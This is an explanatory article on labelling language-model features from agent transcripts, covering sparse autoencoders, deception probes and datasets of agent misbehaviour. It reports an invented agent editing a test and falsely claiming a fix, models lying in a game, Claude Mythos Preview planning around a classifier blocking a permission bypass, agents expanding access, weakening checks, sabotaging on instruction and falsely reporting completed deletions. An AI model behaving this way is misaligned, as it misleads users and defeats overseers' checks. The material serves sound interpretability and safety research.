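# Using agent transcripts to label features for intent and planning in language models

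## Features, their labels and agent transcripts

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, they compute long lists of numbers that no engineer designed and that have no obvious meaning. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent. One common method breaks the numbers up into *features*, each of which ideally represents one concept. A second language model then writes a short description of each feature, called its *label*, based on passages where the feature was strongly active. These passages usually come from web pages, books and similar writing.

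Language models now also work as *agents*, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as file editors and web browsers. Each run leaves a full log, called the *agent transcript*, and researchers can label features using passages from these transcripts instead of web pages. The switch matters most for features that concern goals, concealment and strategy, because of how features and their labels are produced.

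### Features and sparse autoencoders

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At every token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called the *activation*. Each number belongs to one *neuron*, and neurons are hard to interpret one at a time because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) summarises as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Concepts then correspond to overlapping directions in the space of activations.

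A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to pull the directions apart. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, and it learns by trying to reproduce its own input:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, f lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ small. The first term punishes bad reconstruction, and the second punishes activity, so that most features stay at zero most of the time. (Some designs drop the penalty and simply keep the few largest features.)

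In a small example, the activation has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder and decoder use the same directions, and all offsets are zero. For x = (1.9, 0.2), the dot products with the three directions are 1.9, −0.78 and −1.12. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving f = (1.9, 0, 0), so only the first feature is active. The decoder returns 1.9 × (1, 0) = (1.9, 0), which differs from the input by (0, 0.2).

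Real dictionaries are far larger. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses SAEs with 131,000 features each for Google's Gemma 2 9B. On an average token, between 30 and 66 of an SAE's features are active, depending on the layer. Training does not give the features names. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has an entry for feature 30301 of 32,768 in the small model GPT-2. Another language model wrote its label, "occurrences of the name 'Neil'".

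### How a feature gets its label

The standard procedure has five steps.

1. Run a large collection of text, the corpus, through the model.
2. Record how active each feature is on every token.
3. Keep passages on which the feature is active, often only the strongest. These are its *activating examples*.
4. Show short *windows* of text around the active tokens to a language model, the *explainer*, which writes the label.
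5. Give the label to a language model that has to predict the feature's activity on text the explainer did not see, and compare the predictions with the real activity.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this loop at OpenAI and applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They took 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from the model's training data and showed GPT-4 the five excerpts on which a neuron reached its highest activity, according to the account by Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. GPT-4 then received the label alone and predicted the neuron's activity token by token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity:

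r = Σ (a − ā)(â − m) / √( Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (â − m)² )

where a is the real activity, â the predicted activity, ā and m are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens. Predictions that rise and fall exactly with the neuron score 1, and useless ones score about 0.

The results were poor. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average score of 0.15 across 307,200 neurons, with only about 1,000 scoring above 0.8. Part of the problem was the choice to explain neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that when the OpenAI team searched for better directions in one layer, the average rose from 0.147 to 0.718, although the search used the score itself as its target, which inflates the second number. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and found high error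 rates even among those GPT-4 was most confident about, so even a high-scoring label is still a hypothesis.

Paulo and colleagues applied the loop to SAE features. They ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a general corpus for training language models, through the models in batches of 256 tokens. They gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 examples per feature, each 32 tokens long, at about $200 per million features. They also replaced token-by-token prediction with tests that take less compute. In *detection*, the scoring model predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, it gets passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the label. For one of the large Gemma dictionaries, the median detection score was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random.

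The choice of example passages changed the labels, and no sampling rule was best for every feature. When the explainer was given only the passages that activated one feature most strongly, it labeled the feature "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. With passages from the whole range of activity, the label also covered buffs and the television character Buffy, and its fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. For another feature, the wider sample produced only a vague label about prepositions and articles, while the strongest passages had pointed clearly to food.

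Paulo and colleagues released their code as a library called Delphi, which Parkhamchuk and Payne describe as the current standard. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for 50 features of a small Gemma model by hand and rejected 19. Seven of these had the wrong breadth, seven described the input when the feature was about the model's output, three were unreadable and two were wrong. The sample was small and came from one layer, and they used their own criteria. They then built an agent that could test its hypotheses before settling on a label. It averaged 81.6% on the automatic scores, against Delphi's 83.8%. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, instead report an improvement over one-shot labels, using their own mix of measures.

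The method used to score labels has problems. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, whose activating examples are 17-token windows that nearly always have the strongest token in the middle. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the label reached 0.838. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code. With the marks on non-activating examples placed at random, the rule still scored 0.880, though its lead over the models was no longer statistically clear. In both cases, a score in the 0.80s on these items is weak evidence that a label is right.

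### Why the corpus limits the label

An explainer can only label what the corpus contains, so a feature that never fires on the corpus gets no label. In a 131,000-feature dictionary, 15% of the features never fired on the RedPajama-v2 sample. Paulo and colleagues found that only 1% never fired on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data.

If a feature fires on several kinds of text but the corpus contains only one of them, the label will describe only that kind. This mistake is hard to notice because the test passages come from the same corpus and also lack the other kinds, so the label still scores well.

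Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this by accident in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an earlier language model from Google that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The team fed it 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, they picked the ten sentences in a corpus that activated it most.

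On the Quora questions, neuron 221 looked like a detector for song titles, because its top sentences asked what particular songs meant. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. A label based on only one corpus would have seemed clear and certain but been wrong.

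To see how common this was, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were those that most activated a neuron or were chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Sets from random directions in BERT's activation space showed patterns 82% of the time, so a convincing pattern among the sentences that most activate a direction is poor evidence that the direction represents anything.

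Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to three causes. First, the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so a simple classifier can tell them apart. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along a direction tend to resemble one another. Third, people see patterns too easily. One annotator averaged 0.56 patterns per direction and another averaged 1.6. Some meaning did carry over between corpora. Within a single corpus, for 23% to 30% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activity rose. This held in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs. They advise testing an interpretation on several datasets.

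SAE features should suffer less from this than BERT's neurons, because SAEs are designed to separate concepts that neurons mix. The label scores give some support, since the median detection score rose only from 0.74 to 0.76 when the Pile replaced RedPajama-v2. But both corpora are broad collections of general text, and agent logs look like neither. Chen also cites van der Ben and colleagues (2026), who found that settings such as the corpus and which examples were sampled changed scores more than the SAE's design did.

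### The parts of an agent transcript

The log below is invented. In it, a company is using an agent to work on software that comes with *tests*, small programs that check whether the software gives the right answers.

| Step | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | Standing instructions: the agent may edit the program but must leave the tests alone |
| 2 | User | A request to get every test passing before the afternoon's release |
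| 3 | Agent, reasoning | A plan to run the tests first and see what fails |
| 4 | Agent, tool call | A command that runs the tests |
| 5 | Tool output | 41 of 42 tests pass; one that checks dates fails |
| 6 | Agent, reasoning | A proper repair means rewriting the date code; changing the answer the test expects would be quicker |
| 7 | Agent, tool call | An edit to the test file |
| 8 | Tool output | Confirmation that the file has changed |
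| 9 | Agent, tool call, with its output | A second run, in which all 42 tests pass |
| 10 | Agent, reply | A message to the user that the date bug is fixed and all tests pass |

Four parties contribute text to this transcript, and the model reads it all as one stream. Steps 5 and 8 are *tool output*, which the agent reads but did not write. A *role mask* tags every token with its source, so researchers can separate the agent's own words from those it only read. The transcript shows only fragments of the *environment state*, which includes the actual contents of the files, their permissions, and whether a colleague reviews changes before release.

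### Topic, intent and planning

A *topic feature* responds to a subject. A topic feature for lying would be active on an encyclopedia article about perjury, a review of a spy novel, and a sentence condemning liars, so its activity would not by itself show that an agent intends to lie. An *intent feature* responds to what the agent is trying to bring about, and not only to the words present.

The message at step 10 is false but contains no words about deceit, so we wouldn't expect a feature for the topic of lying to activate on it. The same feature would have activated if the tool at step 5 had returned a news story about fraud, even though the agent was doing nothing wrong. In a hypothetical second log, the agent rewrites the date code at step 7, as it should, and sends exactly the same message at step 10, which is now true. A feature that is active on the first message but not the second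 is responding to something beyond the wording. It might still be responding only to the fact that a test file changed, and ruling that out takes more careful comparisons.

Inside the model, the two kinds may not be so clearly separate. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), whom Ronge and colleagues quote, found single features that respond to both code with security holes and abstract discussion of security holes. "Security vulnerabilities" would be a fair label for such a feature, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the feature's activity at a given moment means the model is discussing a flaw or writing one.

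*Planning features* are active before an action, represent that action or its goal, and help to produce it. In the invented log, one might become active at step 6, while the agent considers the shortcut, and contribute to the edit at step 7. Text alone can show the timing, but researchers have to intervene to show that the feature helped to cause the edit. They can do this by *steering*, for example, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction while the model runs and observing the effect on its behaviour.

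The standard pipeline already has trouble labelling *output features*, which are related to planning features but simpler. Paulo and colleagues describe them as easier to explain by what they make the model write than by what it has just read. One of their examples makes the model more likely to write words about reputation and has no simple description in terms of the preceding text. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that about 15% of the features they examined were output features and that the automated methods mislabelled all of them. A human expert labelled one of these features as anticipating a word related to applications. That label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's label, which described the input and missed the mechanism, scored 85.5%. These features look ahead only a word or so, whereas an agent's plan may look ahead several steps.

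Web text is a poor place to look for intent because it mostly describes schemes from outside. A reporter covering an embezzlement trial already knows what the accused did and calls it embezzlement, as does the judge. Novelists usually name their characters' schemes too. Web corpora also contain real deception, such as phishing messages and fake reviews, but a fake review doesn't record what its writer knew or who paid for it, so an explainer that reads one has only the praise for the product to work from. Confessions come closer to recording intent, but people tend to write them afterwards.

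An agent's transcript records the instruction at step 1, the obstacle at step 5, and the choice between steps 6 and 7. Anyone who has all three can see that the reply at step 10 is false. But these steps may be far apart. The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built to label features ran for 60,000 to 350,000 tokens on its longer investigations, while the explainers in the standard pipeline read windows of 32 or 64 tokens.

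## Where existing labels fail on deception

A feature whose label mentions deception may not become active when the model lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested this with a game that rewards lying. Most of the deception features the team checked stayed inactive during the lies, and adjusting such features in a second model rarely stopped it from lying. The study is small, and the team calls its findings preliminary.

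### A game that rewards lying

The team adapted the party game Secret Hitler. Three of the five players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is the Fascist Leader. The Fascists win if the group elects the Leader as president within ten rounds; otherwise, the Liberals win. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and a new president can pardon offenders.

The model receives a prewritten history of five rounds, in which it is the Fascist Leader, and starts playing in round six. Three players have just nominated it for president, and two have asked it directly which party it belongs to. It then has to give a speech. Claiming to be a Liberal would be a lie, and telling the truth would probably lose it the game, so most trials end in a clear lie or a clear admission.

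DeLeeuw and colleagues report that all 38 models they tested lied at least once. Leading models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lied every time, while Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 trials. Some of the smallest models were too confused about their role to play the game. The team also tried six models on a version without the politics, about snails and slugs, and all six lied at least once.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often models lie in general. Each model played between 2 and 30 times, which is too few for useful error bars, and the prompt opens by telling the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this rules out any claim about spontaneous deception. These problems matter less for testing labels, which only requires a clear lie. For that purpose, the bigger limitation is the staged game history, which contains no tools, files or tool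 outputs, so the results may not carry over to real agent transcripts.

### Which features were active

For the first test, the team used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They searched a dictionary of about 16,000 features for labels containing words such as "deception" and "falsehood", then checked whether those features were active when Gemma 2 lied in the game.

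| Feature | Label | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly inactive |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly inactive |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly inactive |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly inactive |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

The secrecy feature's apparent partial success may reflect the game's setting rather than the model's lie. The game has the word "secret" in its title, and its rules keep all roles hidden, so a feature for secrecy as a topic could be active throughout, whether or not the model lied. The team reports no honest speeches for comparison, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

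The inactive features are also hard to interpret because DeLeeuw and colleagues give no activation values and don't specify which tokens they checked. The choice of tokens matters because the rules of the game discuss deception by name. A feature for the topic of deception should be active on the rules even if it is inactive during the speech, so if these features were inactive in both places, their labels are probably wrong. An appendix also describes features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", which contradicts the main result if it means they were active, but not if it means the keyword search found them.

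The team also tested the same Gemma features on a few lies from an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader, traded on inside information and hid this from its manager. The features were again mostly inactive. But Gemma was reading lies that GPT-4 had written, so this result is only evidence about how Gemma recognises another model's lies.

### Turning the features up and down

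The second test used steering. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a dashboard for Llama 3.3 70B that let users set a feature anywhere from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (as active as possible). The team hand-picked more than 100 features with labels about deception, lying, scheming, identity and reporting, and had the model play the snails-and-slugs version.

Suppressing a single deception feature never stopped the model from lying. It lied whether the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the dashboard could change other behavior.

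There were three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but the model became barely coherent.
- Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model confess, in the style of a public apology.
- Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth.

The label seems poor, since nobody would expect a feature for articles and linking words to produce the confessions. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the same kind of mistake in the labels of output features. The last exception weakens the team's broader conclusion, because in that case a feature labeled for deception did affect whether the model lied.

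A feature can also be involved in lying even if suppressing it changes nothing, because other features may carry the same information. DeLeeuw and colleagues raise the possibility that lying depends on features the model also needs to play the game at all. If so, some of the incoherent answers came from trials in which steering removed both the lie and the model's ability to play. The direction of the effect is also unreliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a feature for unsafe code that, when amplified, made the model refuse a risky action.

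### Insider trading

In the last part of the study, the team started from behaviour instead of labels. They wrote 149 prompts based on the insider-trading scenario, gave them to a compressed version of Llama 70B and sorted the responses into three groups: "engagement" if the model made the trade, "helpful" if it found a trade but did not make it, and "refusal" for everything else. Most responses fell into the refusal group.

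They then averaged each SAE feature's activity over the engagement group and over the refusal group, and ranked the features by the size of the difference:

|mean(engagement) − mean(refusal)|

On a two-dimensional map of the activations, the two groups formed separate clusters. The team takes this as evidence that unlabelled features, considered together, can distinguish compliant responses from deceptive ones. But the labels of the top features suggest that the clusters may simply reflect a difference in topic. The four listed concern quantities in data records, securities market rules, financial transactions and code for executing trades.

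A response that makes a trade names a stock and a quantity, while a refusal is more likely to mention the rules. Features for trading topics would separate the two groups even if the model had no representation of deception. The comparison also doesn't isolate lying, because a model that makes the trade counts as engaging whether it reports the trade openly or hides it. To study deception, the team would have had to compare honest and dishonest reports of the same trade.

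With about 65,000 features and 149 prompts, some features will differ between the groups by chance, and the team reports no test on new prompts. The labelled features also come from an SAE for the 8B model, while the responses the team sorted came from the 70B model.

### Four explanations for the inactive features

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels are inaccurate, or that lying is spread across computations that no single feature captures. There are at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

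The label may be wrong. An explainer given a few short passages might have written "deception and betrayal" for a feature that actually responds to unfaithful lovers in novels. Researchers can check this without an agent or a game by running the model on new passages about many kinds of deceit. If the feature is inactive on most of them, it needs a new label.

The SAE's dictionary may lack a feature for the direction in which the model represents its lie. Researchers can test this by training two *probes* (simple classifiers that predict whether a response is a lie), one on the raw activations and one on the SAE features. If only the probe on the raw activations works, the SAE has lost the information.

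The feature may represent deception as a topic. It would then be active on the rules of the game but not on the words "I am a Liberal". The label would accurately describe what the text is about, but using the feature as a lie detector would be a mistake.

The last possibility is that the model doesn't represent its speech as deception. Bluffing is part of this game, and the model is prompted to win, so it might process the speech much as it would a villain's lines in a play. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning includes the statement that it can lie because the system cannot check, which is evidence against this explanation for at least that model. But the team examined features in Gemma 2, a different model. If this explanation is right, a probe that detects lies in ordinary conversations should fail on the game, even if it uses raw activations.

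| Explanation | Labelled feature on new text about deception | Probe on raw activations | Probe on SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | Mostly inactive | Works | Can work, through other features |
| The dictionary lacks the feature | Could be either | Works | Fails, or does much worse |
| The feature represents a topic | Active | Works | Can work, through other features |
| The model doesn't represent the move as deception | Active | Fails on the game | Fails on the game |

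The topic explanation and the missing-feature explanation are both correct if a dictionary contains features for the topic of deception but none for the act of deceiving.

The probes also need careful training data. In the original game, the model is always the Fascist Leader, so a probe could learn to recognise the assigned role and appear to detect lies. A better design would vary the role and the claim separately:

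| Assigned role | Says "I am a Liberal" | Says "I am a Fascist" |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | True | Lie |
| Fascist Leader | Lie | True |

A feature for the word "Liberal" would be active in the left column, and a feature for the Fascist role would be active in the bottom row. Only a feature that compares the claim with the role would be active on both lies and neither truth. Such lies occur in the team's own variants. In "Truthers vs Liars", Qwen2.5-72B led the Truthers but claimed to be a Liar, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet truthfully admitted to being a Liar. The team reports no feature activity for either model.

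### Detecting lies with many features at once

Some evidence suggests that SAE features do carry information about lies. For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. The deceptive answer contradicts facts given in the system prompt. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer to an executive is that nothing unusual has happened.

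They selected 1,598 SAE features for Llama 3.1 8B by searching the labels for deception-related words. For each answer, they took every feature's highest, lowest and average activation and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was deceptive. The detector reached an AUC of 0.903, meaning it scored a randomly chosen deceptive answer above a randomly chosen truthful one about 90% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a detector trained on raw activations reached 0.993.

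For the SAE detector, Cundy and Gleave report the AUC and a curve but no separate rates for missed lies and false alarms. They report that the raw-activation detector catches about 68% of lies when allowed to wrongly flag 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when allowed to flag 1%. If 100 out of 10,000 answers were lies, the detector would catch about 91 of them at the second setting and wrongly flag 99 truthful answers, and the SAE detector would do worse. They expected that the SAE detector might have an advantage when training data was scarce, since its features were already chosen for relevance, but the raw-activation detector was still clearly better with 300 examples.

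This result shows that the 1,598 features together contain useful information, but it doesn't show that their labels are right. The search words included "truth", "evidence", "witness" and "valid" as well as words for lying. Many were fragments such as "testimon", which suggests that the search matched parts of words. If so, "lying" would also have matched "applying", and "fib" would have matched "fiber". The labels were used only to choose the features, and the logistic regression then learned each feature's weight from labelled examples. Cundy and Gleave don't report how well 1,598 randomly chosen features would have done, so it is unknown how much the labels contributed.

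Llama was also only reading these lies, which other language models had written. The detector might therefore be recognising a contradiction between an answer and the system prompt, which is useful but different from recognising an intention to deceive. Wording affects the score too. When Cundy and Gleave wrote a false answer using phrases common in the truthful ones, the raw-activation detector gave it only a 7% probability of being a lie.

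In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) test the missing-feature explanation more directly. They trained probes on raw activations and on Gemma Scope features from the same layer of Gemma 2 27B, using 1,000 examples from Cundy and Gleave's dataset. They tested them on four unfamiliar kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies told by language models. The table gives the AUC of the logistic-regression probes.

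| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model itself | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing a false answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Probes on SAE features did about as well as probes on raw activations, so the dictionary wasn't the main problem. Both were near or below chance on three of the four tests. In the last row, they tended to score lies as more truthful than honest answers, which suggests that they hadn't learned a general signal of deception.

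The activations did contain some information about deception, though. Moustafa and colleagues also asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in "No" as its answer, and trained a new probe on the resulting activations within each test set. These probes reached AUCs between 0.61 and 0.92, with little difference between raw activations and SAE features. They may have picked up quirks of each test set, but the pattern suggests that the model represents different kinds of lie differently. If so, a feature labelled "deception" might correctly detect one kind of lie and stay inactive for the others.

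None of this settles what happened in the Secret Agenda game. Moustafa and colleagues used a dictionary of 131,072 features. DeLeeuw and colleagues searched one about one-eighth that size, which could lack features that the larger one has. The game study needs a pair of probes trained on Gemma 2's own true and false speeches.

### An agent and a blocked permission

Anthropic has published a case in which concealment features did become active during an agent's work. While writing a script, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview tried to include a setting that would bypass permission checks, and a separate safety classifier blocked it. The model agreed that the block was right. A feature labelled as policy violation was active both when the model first tried to include the setting and when it acknowledged the block.

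The model then planned a way around the classifier. It would leave the setting out of the script but make it easy for the user to add later, and explain this in a comment. While it wrote the comment, several features with labels about evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, though the comment mentioned none of these. The classifier also blocked this second attempt, and the model then wrote a clean script.

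This is hard to explain if such features only respond to topics in the words being written. They might still be responding to topics earlier in the transcript, since the model had just read that its first attempt was blocked and had discussed why. A transcript in which the model meets the same block but complies would help test this. If the secrecy features were inactive there, the earlier text could not explain why they were active in the original transcript.

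The method also differs from that of DeLeeuw and colleagues, who chose features by label and then checked whether those features were active. In this episode, Anthropic began with suspicious behaviour and reported which features were active. In a large dictionary, some of those may have sinister labels by coincidence, and Anthropic's account doesn't include how often the same features are active in ordinary coding sessions. This matters because Anthropic's large-scale monitoring also found transcripts in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept, and the company had to filter these out.

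Anthropic also warns against reading too much into the labels. It used an *activation verbalizer*, a model trained to describe in words what another model's activation at one token represents. The descriptions suggested that Mythos Preview considered the workaround legitimate and thought it right to leave the choice to the user. These descriptions can include invented details, so they don't prove what the model represented. Anthropic still concludes that the secrecy and policy-violation features track the model getting round a check, not a belief that doing so is wrong. A person who saw only the label "secrecy" would probably suspect bad faith, so "getting round a check" would be a safer label for this episode.

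## Choosing and building the transcript set

Anthropic's permission case is a single episode, which is not enough evidence for a label. In the standard pipeline, the explainer reads 40 passages per feature. For a concealment feature, those passages should come from many tasks, and the researcher also needs honest passages for comparison. There are five main sources for these passages.

| Source | For | Against |
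|---|---|---|
| Deployment logs | Real users and unscripted behaviour | Clear deception is rare, and the logs contain private information |
| Training logs | Huge supply, with a fair amount of rule-breaking | Usually only the developer has them, and the model keeps changing |
| Benchmark runs | Known tasks with checkable results, often public | Few natural cases of deception |
| Staged scenarios | Many lies for the effort, plus honest runs of the same tasks | The model may notice that it is in a test |
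| Synthetic dialogues | Cheap, with any kind of lie on demand | No agent actually did the task |

### Logs from real use

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents from more than 700 public GitHub projects. The sessions include about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. More than 6,600 sessions include the agent's reasoning, which is often the best record of what it was trying to do. The developers all chose to log their work publicly, so they may not be typical users.

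*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that developers exported to GitHub using a tool called SpecStory. *SWE-Together* (2026) credits three more sets of donated sessions, called DataClaw, Pi and Hyperswitch.

Public logs still raise questions of licensing and privacy. Baumann and colleagues include only projects whose licences allow redistribution. They remove names, email addresses and phone numbers, as well as access keys and other credentials. Their ethics statement mentions removing personal details only from prompts and replies, so anyone reusing the data should also check the tool outputs for them. These outputs may contain details of people who never agreed to take part, such as customers in a company's database.

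Feature labelling creates two further privacy risks. The explainer model may run on another company's servers, which would then receive the passages. Researchers often publish activating examples next to each label, as Neuronpedia does, so a private passage could end up on a public page.

Removing private details can also damage the evidence. If every name becomes the same placeholder, an email to the wrong person looks just like an email to the right one, and some features may respond to the placeholder itself. Numbered placeholders keep people distinct. A company with its own logs can do better by recording activations on the original text and removing details only from the passages it shows to others.

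### The arithmetic of rare events

Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. It found no clear cases in the final version. At exactly one in a million, finding 20 examples would on average take

20 / 0.000001 = 20,000,000 transcripts.

With such small numbers, luck matters. A researcher who wanted a 95% chance of finding at least 20 would need about 28 million.

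The one-in-a-million figure counts only the cover-ups that the monitor detected. If the monitor caught only one in ten, the true rate would be ten in a million, and the missed cases would probably be the subtle ones. Anthropic says that none of the attempts it detected to get round restrictions were subtle. This may be because the model doesn't make subtle attempts or because the monitor misses them. Anthropic also warns that cover-ups may be more common in other kinds of work.

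A monitor that wrongly flagged one honest transcript in 10,000 would produce about 2,000 false alarms in 20 million transcripts, and someone would have to sort through them to find the 20 real cases.

Milder misbehaviour is far more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own work. A language model judged each session for *overselling* (telling the user that work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports) and *monitor evasion* (weakening a check on the agent's work without permission).

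| | Overselling, any | Overselling, severe | Monitor evasion, any | Monitor evasion, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own sessions | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

At a rate of 1.8%, finding 20 severe cases of overselling would take only about 1,100 sessions. This rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because the two organisations studied different models and users and counted different things. Transluce's "severe" category includes pushing unreviewed code into a live product, even when the agent doesn't hide it.

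One user supplied almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases in these sessions, possibly because their projects had unusually explicit review rules. A feature that responds to that user's projects could easily be mislabeled as an evasion feature, so a sample should limit the number of sessions per user. Transluce also found lies by omission harder to catch than false statements, because the judge has to check the whole transcript for something missing. Concealment is therefore likely to be underrepresented among the flagged cases.

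### Training logs and benchmark runs

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of tasks and receives a score for each. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of these attempts for Mythos Preview and used another model to summarise them and flag odd behaviour. In about 0.2% of episodes, the model had given itself more access after running into a restriction. In about 0.05%, it had tried to get round limits on its network access. At those rates, finding 20 examples would take about 10,000 episodes for the first behaviour and 40,000 for the second. Most developers could collect that many episodes, but examples of a model breaking a rule do not necessarily show it hiding what it did.

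Training logs also contain cases that look worse than they are. In one episode, the task required deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Someone searching the logs for wrongdoing might include this episode, even though the model had found a valid workaround for the missing tool.

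Benchmark runs are easier for outsiders to obtain. Baumann and colleagues list eight public collections of coding-agent runs without prompts from real users, including SWE-smith-trajectories, CoderForge-Preview and the Agent Data Protocol. These are good sources of ordinary behaviour. The most useful public set for misbehaviour is MALT, from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks, and 7,179 of the runs are public.

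| Kind of run | Number |
|---|---|
| Natural, reward hacking (getting round the rules of a task) | 103 |
| Natural, giving up with plenty of resources left | 32 |
| Natural, reasoning about elements of the task | 15 |
| Natural, other behaviour, such as noticing the evaluation | 34 |
| Prompted, mostly deliberate failure or sabotage | 1,505 |
| Benign, reviewed by a person | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not reviewed | 8,229 |

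A run can have several labels, so the 184 natural labels belong to about 170 runs. METR found the reward-hacking runs by looking for suspicious scores and keywords, then reviewed each by hand. It warns that the counts don't show how often models behave this way.

The presumed benign runs would make a poor honest group because METR expects 6% of them to be mislabeled. That is about 490 runs, nearly three times as many as the natural runs with a known problem. The 1,014 reviewed runs are a safer choice for that group.

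The prompted runs are even less suitable for labelling intent. METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks without getting caught. The model's reasoning often mentioned this instruction, so METR had another model edit those phrases out. In one run, the model wrote that it was "supposed to" sabotage the task, and the edit changed this to wanting to. These edits make sense for testing monitors, which was METR's purpose. But an explainer given the edited version would see a wish to do harm, when the original model was following an instruction.

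### Scenarios that tempt an agent to lie

Because deception is rare, researchers usually create situations in which lying is tempting. *DecepEval* (2026) contains 1,532 test cases in 28 professional settings. Each case has a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. The additions raised the rate of deception across nine models, including models that seldom deceived in the neutral version.

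In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built longer tasks with working tools. They started from 257 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for email, shopping, payments and music, and made 477 variants that each put the agent under one of six kinds of pressure. Each variant has a matching version with the same request but no pressure.

| Pressure | Variants | How it works |
|---|---|---|
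| Authority | 190 | A message invokes a duty to an organisation that conflicts with the user's request |
| Tool or file corruption | 123 | A tool fails or returns altered data |
| Performance | 55 | A limit on queries makes it hard to check the work |
| Sycophancy | 48 | The task includes a competing preference or premise |
| Sponsorship | 47 | The task favours particular options |
| Self-preservation | 14 | A notice threatens the agent's future use |

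The agent can always respond honestly, for example by telling the user what went wrong. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up an email account but used up its allowed searches before deleting anything. It reported that it had deleted all the relevant messages.

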